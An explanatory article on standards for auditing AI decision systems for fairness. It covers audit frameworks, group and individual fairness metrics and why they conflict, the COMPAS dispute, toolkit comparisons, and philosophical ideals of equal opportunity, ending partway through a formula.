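# Fairness and non-discrimination standards for auditing AI systems

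## What does it mean to audit an AI system for fairness?

Banks use AI systems to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and employers use them to score job applications. These systems learn from records of past cases, so they can also learn past disadvantage. A fairness audit compares how such a system treats different groups, such as women and men, with a stated requirement for how it should treat them. These audits matter because unfair treatment can do serious harm. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning system to detect errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system used nationality as a risk factor and gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores, and tens of thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud (Deman, 2026, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*).

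Much of the difficulty in auditing an AI system for fairness lies in choosing the standard. An auditor with enough data can measure a gap between groups quite precisely, but measurement can't determine which gaps matter or how large a gap is tolerable. Someone has to decide that before testing starts, and lawmakers, standards bodies, companies and the people affected by the system decide it differently.

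### What makes an examination an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies the audit criteria. These criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, and they may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or an organisation's own policy. Each comparison produces a finding of conformity or nonconformity, and the findings together support a conclusion. ISO hopes that auditors who work separately will reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

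So an audit needs a criterion, evidence, and a judgment that other people can check. A statistic alone, such as a system inviting 34% of women and 38% of men to interview, lacks the criterion. It becomes an audit finding when someone compares it with a requirement and records how they did so.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target, made so that someone can be held to account for the result. This definition excludes academic work that studies fairness in the abstract, without examining a real system. An audit has four stages: identifying what harm to look for, naming the standard, analysing performance, and taking the results to people who can act on them.

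AI auditing also grew out of social science experiments that test whether group membership changes a decision when other factors are held constant. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) traces the idea of an "algorithm audit" to a 2014 proposal by Sandvig and colleagues, who were inspired by those experiments and suggested methods ranging from reading a system's code to testing it with simulated users.

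The field is still young, and people use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of how AI components work together in larger systems. More than 66% were concepts or proposals, most had no external and independent auditor, and overall they looked more like ordinary evaluations than formal audits. In March 2026 the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) asked member states to "initiate the development of standards for discrimination audits", which suggests that those standards are far from settled.

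### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) is the most explicit attempt to apply the discipline of an older profession, financial auditing, to algorithms. Investors and lenders cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on an outside auditor's opinion that the accounts contain no material misstatement. People subject to an algorithm are in much the same position. To serve them, Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", an independent external evaluation that determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard.

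In this framework, audit criteria are conditions that an auditor can verify, and the system must satisfy all of them. Each must be definite enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets it. The framework also requires that the criteria be standardised and public, that the audit measure compliance with a named framework, that the auditors be trained and accredited, and that at least part of the result be public.

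The auditor begins by learning how the system works and where the company uses it. The company then submits documents meant to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor checks whether the documents are accurate, for instance by watching staff rerun a bias calculation, and publishes a report that marks each criterion as met or unmet. A certificate records whether the system passed.

Under this arrangement the company does the testing and the auditor verifies it. Lam and colleagues prefer this to direct testing by the auditor, partly because it is efficient and partly because auditors who run the tests may not be independent enough to judge them. The argument has some force, but an auditor who only reads what the company supplies can end up rubber-stamping it, a risk that they acknowledge. All of them work for BABL AI, which sells audits of this kind, and they disclose that wider adoption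 of audits is in its business interest.

A criterion audit can be no better than the law or standard behind it. Little stops an auditor from making the audit easy to pass, so companies can go "opinion shopping" for a lenient auditor. The result may be what *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes as "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

### Who audits, and what they examine

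Writers disagree about whether to call an outside auditor hired by the company external or internal. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say external. Birhane and colleagues say internal, because a contract ties the auditor to the company. Three terms are clearer. Internal audits are done by the company's own staff, commissioned audits by an outside firm the company hires, and independent audits by a regulator, journalist, researcher or campaign group the company did not hire.

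Auditors with more access to an AI system tend to have less credibility. Internal auditors can see almost everything, but outsiders put little trust in their work, partly because, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes, companies seldom publish the results. Independent auditors have no client to please, but they struggle to get information and may face retaliation or attacks on their methods when they publish. Lam and colleagues doubt that work without formal access to the system counts as an audit in the usual sense, whereas Birhane and colleagues count it as auditing.

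How much access a fairness audit needs is partly an empirical question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small decision models with varying gaps between two groups, then trained other models as auditors to estimate each gap. They varied the number of queries the auditor could make (from 4 to 100), the size of the auditing model, and how much access it had to the system's internals. More queries and a larger auditing model improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. These were toy systems with five inputs and synthetic data, so the exact trade-off will not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. Still, it makes sense that an outsider with plenty of outputs can measure a gap in decisions, because the gap is a property of the outputs, though measuring it does not explain why it exists.

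Audits also differ in what they examine. In a survey of 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, Birhane and colleagues distinguished audits of data sets, audits of models or products, and "ecosystem" audits, which include the people and institutions around a system. A data audit might check whether the training records include enough women. A model audit examines the model's outputs. An audit of the whole decision process follows those outputs to the point where they affect someone.

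The difference matters in hiring. Lam and colleagues describe software that lists candidates over several pages, with recruiters much more likely to contact those on the first page. A small difference in scores between groups could then lead to a large difference in interviews, which an auditor who looked only at the scores would miss. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes the wide view in its audit toolkit, where it tells organisations to consider fairness from project design and procurement onwards.

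### Bias, discrimination and fairness

Bias here means that a system's scores or errors are systematically skewed in one direction for one group. The word does not necessarily imply blame. The international technical report on bias in AI, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, says that some bias is necessary for a system to meet its objectives, and distinguishes this from "unwanted bias". A hiring tool, for example, should favour people who can do the job. Other definitions do imply blame, such as the European Commission's, which Deman reports as defining algorithmic bias as errors that "create unfair outcomes". Readers of an audit report therefore need to know which sense the auditor is using.

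Discrimination is a legal or moral wrong. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic (an attribute such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination). The Academy of European Law gives the example of a company that will hire only men as AI developers. Indirect discrimination means an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a model might discriminate indirectly if it chose people for redundancy by their working hours in a sector where more women work part-time. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

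Fairness is the wider ideal, and it includes things that comparing group rates cannot detect. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* gives the example of an employer that checks whether its system shortlists women and men in proportion. This check does not assess the terms of employment on offer or whether the shortlisted people suit the job.

A lending example in the same guidance shows how bias, discrimination and unfairness differ. A bank tests its credit model and finds that it tends to give women lower scores, which is bias in the plain sense. This may not be unlawful discrimination, because the bank may be able to show that using the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Even if the bank won that legal argument, it could still face the complaint that it had treated women unfairly, for example because it had never collected enough data about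 them to judge them well.

### From a score to a decision

A system that screens job applicants usually produces a score, and the employer applies a cut-off to make the decision, for example by inviting everyone who scores 70 or more and rejecting the rest. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an applicant is invited and whether they could do the job, which the employer does not know when it decides. Inviting a qualified applicant is a true positive, and inviting an unqualified one is a false positive. Rejecting a qualified applicant is a false negative, and rejecting an unqualified one is a true negative. Lowering the cut-off turns some false negatives into true positives but also produces more false positives.

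"Positive" refers to what the system is looking for, which can be bad for the person. In fraud detection, a false positive is an innocent claimant flagged as suspicious.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 men and 500 women apply to one company.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified and invited (true positives) | 160 | 140 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 40 | 60 |
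| Unqualified and invited (false positives) | 30 | 30 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 270 | 270 |
| All invited | 190 | 170 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome in question, here being qualified. It is 40% for both sexes in this example, though real groups often differ. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision, here an invitation. It is 38% for men and 34% for women. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the system invites, which is 80% for men and 70% for women. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it invites, which is 10% for each sex.

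### From a value to a verdict

Suppose the company now asks an auditor whether its system is fair. Answering takes four steps, and each requires somebody to make a choice that the data don't determine.

The company says it values equal treatment. Its managers may mean that the system should ignore sex. An applicant may mean that equally good candidates should have equal chances, and a campaigner may mean that women should get as many of the jobs as men. Even ignoring sex is harder than it looks, because deleting the "sex" field leaves in proxies, which are other variables, such as occupation, that can stand in for sex.

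The auditor needs a criterion that evidence can satisfy or fail. One option, called demographic parity, is that the system should invite women and men at the same rate. Another, called equal opportunity, is that it should invite *qualified* women and men at the same rate. To apply equal opportunity, someone must decide who counts as qualified. If the company relies on its managers' past ratings of staff, the auditor will be treating any prejudice in those ratings as fact.

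The **metric** is the quantity that the auditor computes. For demographic parity, a common choice is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here it is 34 divided by 38, or 0.89. The ratio depends on which outcome counts as selection. If the company hires 40 of the men and 28 of the women, the ratio for hires is 0.70. Under the criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for hiring tools, the company must justify which outcome it counts, and the auditor must judge whether the justification is adequate. The company must also explain its choice of data set and how it learned applicants' sex and ethnicity.

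Whether the company passes depends partly on the threshold the auditor uses. The four-fifths rule, a familiar American rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. By that rule, the company passes on interviews and fails on hires. An auditor might instead test whether chance could explain the gap. On a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap in hires at least this large about 13% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the company would pass on hires. It would fail on equal opportunity, because the gap between qualified men and qualified women would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

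Cen and Alur compare this last step to a trial. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the system complies, and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. Under that presumption, requiring stronger evidence clears more systems that break the rule but condemns fewer that follow it, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether companies or applicants bear more of the mistakes. Financial auditors can also decline to give a verdict. One of their four standard opinions is a "disclaimer", in which the auditor explains why they cannot give an opinion. Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

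## What can an auditor measure, and why do the measures conflict?

An auditor of a selection tool can learn up to three things about each applicant: which group they belong to, whether the tool selected them, and whether they were qualified. The common group fairness metrics combine these facts in different ways. When the base rate (the share of applicants who are qualified) differs between groups, a tool that satisfies one metric will usually fail another, even though each metric seems to measure whether the tool works equally well for everyone. This conflict is arithmetical, so it applies to human decision-makers as much as to AI systems.

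### Measures that compare groups

In the table below, A is the group with the higher selection rate. P(selected given A) is the share of group A that the tool selects, and P(selected given qualified, A) is the share of group A's qualified members that it selects.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Impact ratio | P(selected given B) ÷ P(selected given A) |
| Demographic parity | P(selected given A) = P(selected given B) |
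| Equal opportunity | P(selected given qualified, A) = P(selected given qualified, B) |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, and also P(selected given unqualified, A) = P(selected given unqualified, B) |
| Predictive parity | P(qualified given selected, A) = P(qualified given selected, B) |
| Calibration | P(qualified given score s, A) = P(qualified given score s, B), for every score s |

Demographic parity holds when the impact ratio is 1. An auditor can check it without knowing who was qualified, but a tool can pass while choosing badly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same share of each group. This can happen by accident if the lender has little data about one group. Demographic parity also rules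 out a perfect tool whenever base rates differ, because a tool that selected exactly the qualified people would select a larger share of one group. Equal selection rates can also conceal unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model might favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the biases cancel out.

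Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as improvements on demographic parity, and a tool that always predicts correctly satisfies both. Equal opportunity is weaker because it places no condition on how the tool treats unqualified people. To check either criterion, an auditor needs a reliable record of who was qualified, but a lender or employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

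Predictive parity requires a tool to have equal precision in each group. Precision, also known as positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of the people the tool selected who were qualified. Predictive parity matters most to whoever relies on the decision. If precision is lower for women, for example, an interviewer has a reason to take a woman's invitation less seriously than a man's.

Calibration applies to the score, before anyone sets a cut-off. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the probability, so that in each group 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. Although calibration resembles predictive parity, a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off, as Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose an employer invites everyone who scores at least 0.5, and the invited members of group A all score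 0.9 while those of group B all score 0.6. If the scores are calibrated in the stricter sense, precision is 90% for group A and 60% for group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the resulting gap in precision is at most twice the largest calibration error.

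### Individual fairness

Group metrics compare averages, so a tool can satisfy them and still treat particular people unfairly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives examples of how employers could achieve demographic parity while treating minority candidates unfairly. One employer deliberately selects weak candidates from a minority group to build a case that hiring from it wastes money, so that he can discriminate in future. Another expects an audit and interviews enough minority candidates to pass, without taking care to find the best ones.

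Dwork and colleagues proposed a criterion for pairs of people instead: the tool should treat similar people similarly. To make this exact, they assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different they are for the task at hand. The tool M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The criterion is that for every pair

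D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

If the only outcomes are an invitation and a rejection, D is the difference between two applicants' chances of an invitation. Applicants at a distance of 0.05 may differ by at most five percentage points. A cut-off score of 70 can violate this limit by a wide margin, because it rejects everyone who scores 69 and invites everyone who scores 70. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow the tool to make some decisions partly at random.

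The difficulty is finding the distance. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether five years away from work to raise children makes an applicant different from one with an unbroken career. Dwork and colleagues hoped that a regulator would impose a distance or a civil rights organisation would propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. They acknowledge that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that even writing down a suitable distance could be infeasible for a very large population.

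Individual fairness therefore still requires a value judgment, which is made in choosing how to measure the distance between people. Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the distance so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, on the view that unequal access to resources has left some of the disadvantaged group's potential undeveloped. Two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same tool if only one of them accepted that adjustment. Individual fairness also does not guarantee equal results for groups. If most members of one group are far from most members of the other, the tool may treat the groups very differently and still satisfy the criterion.

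### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, with 500 qualified in group A and 200 in group B. The tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly.

The tool selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from group A. It selects 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group B, because B has many more unqualified applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 32%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.64, below the four-fifths threshold. Precision is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. The tool passes an audit for equalized odds but fails one for demographic parity or predictive parity.

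The company could try to fix the results for group B. The table shows two attempts that leave group A's figures unchanged.

| | Group A | Group B, original | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal selection (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 160 | 40 | 300 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
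| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

To raise B's precision to 80% while still selecting 160 qualified people, the tool can select only 40 unqualified people, which cuts B's false positive rate from 20% to 5%. Unqualified people in group A are then four times as likely to be selected as those in group B. The impact ratio also falls to 0.40, the ratio of the two base rates (20% to 50%), because groups with the same true positive rate and the same precision must have selection rates in proportion to their base rates. This change also requires a better tool, since simply raising B's cut-off would exclude some of the 160 qualified people as well.

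To equalise selection rates, the tool must select 500 people from group B, of whom at most 200 can be qualified, so its precision for B cannot exceed 40%. The company could instead select only 200 people from each group. A very accurate tool could then select only qualified people, but it would take every qualified member of B and at most 40% of the qualified members of A, which would violate equal opportunity, this time to A's disadvantage.

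### Why the conflict is general

Chouldechova derived the equation behind this example. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The tool selects TPR × p × N qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified people. The number of unqualified people it selects for each qualified one is therefore

FPR × (1 − p) ÷ (TPR × p)

Precision gives the same quantity in another way. If 80% of the selected people are qualified and 20% are not, the tool selects 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 unqualified people for each qualified one, and in general (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

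FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A in the example, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so the same precision and true positive rate give 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, the 5% in the table. Whenever base rates differ, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates must have unequal false positive rates. The only exception is a tool with 100% precision, which may still miss qualified people but has a false positive rate of zero in both groups because it selects no one unqualified.

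In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

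The proof is short. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate, because 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, 30% of those who score 0.3 are, and so on. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people, which the other two conditions make the same in both groups. Each group's average score is then (1 − p)x + py, and this must equal p. For groups A and B in the example,

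0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the score would have to be 0 for every unqualified person and 1 for every qualified person. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist, but a tool could still fail the conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues' simplest example of a score that meets all three is one that is the same for everyone, which is useless for choosing between applicants.

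Demographic parity also conflicts with other fairness measures. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three requirements. These are independence (the distribution of scores is the same in each group), separation (the distribution is the same in each group among qualified people, and likewise among unqualified people) and sufficiency (each score means the same thing in every group). They correspond to demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, respectively.

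Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Each criterion compares one kind of average between the groups, and groups that differ at all can match on every average in the list and still differ on another. This holds even when base rates are equal. The theorem counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible violation, and some differences are harmless, so the result is less damaging to auditors than it sounds. For a yes-or-no decision, a short list of rates describes everything that the decisions, outcomes and group labels can reveal. The theorem matters more for scores with many values, where groups can match at every cut-off an auditor checks and differ at another.

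### The COMPAS dispute

Matsui Smola and Smola recount that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The same conflict arose in 2016 in a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores with court and jail records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or more as "higher risk". A false positive is someone in the higher-risk group who was not arrested for a new offence within those two years.

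| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Flores and colleagues found that the score was well calibrated. ProPublica's tables contain evidence for both positions. The two sides disputed some points of method, but they mainly disagreed about which figures in those tables should be used to judge fairness.

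Chouldechova's equation explains why both could be right. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal precision must have some imbalance in its error rates, but not necessarily as much as COMPAS had. The difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants, and the actual figure is 1.91. The actual figure is higher mainly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again (72%, against 52% for white defendants), although its slightly higher precision for Black defendants offsets part of this effect. Northpointe could have spread the errors differently, but Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false positive rate while keeping precision equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

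The error rates matter because a higher-risk label can lengthen a defendant's sentence. Suppose that it adds one year. Under Chouldechova's formula, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not be arrested again. That difference is one year multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Longer criminal records do not fully account for the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants still had 1.72 times the odds of a higher-risk label that white defendants had.

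*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its data set had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

### Is approximate fairness enough?

The impossibility results concern exact equality, and few auditors would fail a tool over a gap of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners may accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 points, and that many models can satisfy several supposedly incompatible criteria within such margins. They calculated which combinations of rates remain possible for given base rates and a given tolerance, then looked for real models on five data sets. They found many with nearly equal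 false positive rates, false negative rates and precision at once, even when base rates differed moderately. Such models were easier to find when the organisation had only a few places to fill.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions to satisfy demographic parity, as well as equalized odds and predictive parity, as nearly as possible. In the paper's experiments, the method improved fairness on the different definitions at once, with little loss of performance.

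This is consistent with the approximate version of their theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How near is near enough in practice depends on the size of the base-rate gap. Chouldechova likewise found that with the COMPAS base rates, even a small tolerance on precision left a large range of possible error rates.

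A tolerance in percentage points can also make a large disparity look small. Suppose a better tool selects 80% of qualified people in both groups A and B, 5% of unqualified people in A and 1.25% of unqualified people in B. Precision is 94% in both groups, and the gap in false positive rates is under four points, so the tool would pass with a tolerance of five points. Yet an unqualified member of A is still four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified member of B, and the impact ratio is still 0.40. Chouldechova's equation implies that when precision and true positive rates are equal across groups, the ratio of false positive rates depends only on the base rates. Bell and colleagues found more acceptable models when there were few places because a tool that selects few people can have low false positive rates, and the difference between two low rates is small.

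Approximately satisfying the conflicting measures is therefore a good response when the groups' base rates are close, as they often are, and the auditor has a reason to care about absolute gaps. But it is a weak response when one group's base rate is several times the other's.

### Different cut-offs for each group

An organisation can also satisfy a chosen criterion by giving each group its own cut-off. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. With a single cut-off, among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people. Hardt and colleagues then calculated the most profitable cut-offs under each criterion. A single cut-off earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic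 parity 69.8%.

Equalized odds cost the lender much more than equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from its more accurate predictions for white borrowers. It had to sort everyone as poorly as the group whose defaults it predicted least accurately. It also needed two cut-offs for each group and a lottery for the people between them. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear this cost, since it can invest in better predictions. Under a single cut-off, the burden of poor predictions falls on borrowers, who can't improve them. The percentages are a poor guide to what a bank would lose today because they depend on old data and on an assumption that the lender breaks even when 18% of borrowers default on at least one account.

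Separate cut-offs let an organisation choose which criterion to satisfy, but Chouldechova's equation still applies to the resulting decisions. If a lender lowers the cut-off for one group to achieve equal opportunity, the borrowers it approves from that group may default more often. The organisation must also know each applicant's group and treat two people with the same score differently because of it. That may be direct discrimination.

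A related proposal applies the criteria at different stages. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that under certain conditions an organisation can have calibrated scores and make final decisions with equal error rates. This is useful if a judge or doctor reads the score directly. The precision of the final decisions still differs between groups, as in the original version of the worked example, where error rates were equal but precision was 80% and 50%.

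### Would better data remove the conflict?

Better data can reduce the conflict. More informative data about applicants bring a tool closer to perfect prediction, where the conflict disappears. More accurate records of outcomes may shrink the difference in base rates, if part of that difference comes from how people measured outcomes. COMPAS is a likely example because its auditors counted arrests. Chouldechova notes that police in the United States solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's figures for 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the recorded base rates will exaggerate the real difference, and every metric that relies on them will be wrong too. But an auditor can seldom obtain the true rates, and some differences in base rates are real.

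Altering the data to make the groups look alike is less promising. Matsui Smola and Smola studied methods that remove information about group membership from the data before training. They proved that when base rates differ, removing this information completely, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. Partial removal can preserve some predictive power, but the tradeoff worsens as the difference in base rates grows.

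An organisation might instead resample its records until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues tried this with hiring data. The results appeared fair on the usual metrics, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study, an experiment social scientists use to detect discrimination. Resampling the records on which an auditor tests the tool does not change the applicants it will assess in use.

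Base rates can also change over time, because people respond to how others judge them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on how a classifier will treat them, and proves that in this model a classifier can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. This is a reason not to treat a group's base rate as fixed, though the result is less useful to an auditor who must judge how a tool treats this year's applicants.

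Even complete and accurate data on groups, scores and outcomes may not show whether a score relies on race. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two constructed cases. In one, the most accurate score uses a person's race or a close substitute for it. In the other, it uses only a feature such as wealth, which directly affects whether the person will repay and happens to correlate with race. Most people would judge these cases differently, but race, score and outcome have exactly the same statistical relationship in both, so every group metric in this section gives identical results. To tell the cases apart, an auditor needs to know the causes behind the data. Auditors also need this knowledge to assess counterfactual fairness, the criterion that a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Hardt and colleagues therefore present their own metrics as a way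 to find problems that need investigation, and warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

### One data set, several verdicts

Audit programs differ in how they turn these metrics into verdicts. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) applied the tests from several audit methods to one model. The model used records from the 1994 US census, a standard data set for this kind of research, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They counted a prediction of more than $50,000 as the favourable decision. They compared two free audit toolkits, Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with the impact ratio from New York City's law on hiring tools and with their own method. The table shows some results on the training data.

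| Test | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360, difference in selection rates | −0.158, bias | −0.072, no bias |
| AI Fairness 360, ratio of selection rates | 2.85, bias | 1.56, bias |
| AI Fairness 360, difference in true positive rates | −0.052, no bias | −0.012, no bias |
| AI Fairness 360, average odds difference (true and false positive rates combined) | 0.058, no bias | 0.017, no bias |
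| Aequitas, ratio of selection rates | 0.35, failed | 0.64, failed |
| Aequitas, ratio of false positive rates | 0.33, failed | 0.70, failed |

For ethnicity, AI Fairness 360 both passed and failed the model on the same gap in selection rates. The figures imply that the model selected about 20% of one group and 13% of the other. The seven-point difference passes the toolkit's test for differences, but the higher rate is 1.56 times the lower, which fails its test for ratios. A small gap between low rates can produce a large ratio. The ratio also changes if the auditor compares rejections instead. The rejection rates are about 80% and 87%, and their ratio of 0.92 would pass a four-fifths test. The two toolkits' results on errors conflict for much the same reason. The model failed in Aequitas because the ratio of false positive rates was far from 1, but passed in AI Fairness 360 because the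 average difference in error rates was small.

The tests of selection and the tests of error conflict because base rates differ between groups. In the original census data, the share of men earning more than $50,000 was 19 percentage points higher than the share of women. A model that makes similar errors for both sexes will reproduce much of that gap, and one that closes the gap must make more errors in women's favour or against men. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that under these toolkits "every model will be deemed unfair". That is true if an auditor applies every test, but an auditor free to choose one test could have reported this model as fair to women.

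Some of the published results should be read with caution. The New York method's impact ratio for ethnicity is listed as 0.369 on the training data, but the ratios from both toolkits imply 0.64. Aequitas's results also show ratios of 0.33 and 0.56 as passes on one test and a ratio of 0.70 as a failure on another. The conflict between the difference and the ratio does not depend on these entries.

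Galdon Clavell and Aumaitre work for Eticas.ai, which develops the rival method that the paper recommends. That method also examines the training data and compares them with the wider population. Using it, they found that the income records were even more unequal between groups than the model's predictions, and they questioned whether anyone should use those records to train or test a model. Comparing the model's outputs with the same records could not reveal this problem. They also found too many white people and men in the data, but they compared a 1994 sample with the 2020 census, so part of the mismatch, at least for ethnicity, may reflect changes in the American population between those years.

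## What idea of fairness does each measure express?

An auditor cannot choose among these measures just by applying the principle of treating like cases alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, that principle can support both sides of the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica compared defendants who were alike in what they later did, while Northpointe compared defendants who were alike in their scores. Choosing between the two requires a view about which similarities matter morally. Every metric depends on such a view, which is usually unstated.

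### Equality of opportunity

Political philosophers distinguish several ideals of equal opportunity. Formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", means that anyone may apply for a position and the selector judges applicants only on relevant qualities. An employer can satisfy it by setting the same educational requirement for women and men, even if prejudice kept many women out of higher education. Substantive equality of opportunity also demands fair access to the qualifications themselves. In John Rawls's version, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Luck egalitarians go further and object to any disadvantage that comes from circumstances people did not choose.

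Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, connected these ideals to the metrics. They divide the influences on a person's prospects into circumstances c, such as race or family background, and "effort" e, which covers everything for which the person is morally accountable, including talent and ambition. Let F(u | c, e) be the distribution of a benefit u among people with circumstances c and effort e. The Rawlsian condition is that for any two sets of circumstances c and c′, and every level of effort,

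F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

Circumstances can also affect how much effort people make. The luck egalitarian condition therefore replaces effort with π, a person's rank within their own group:

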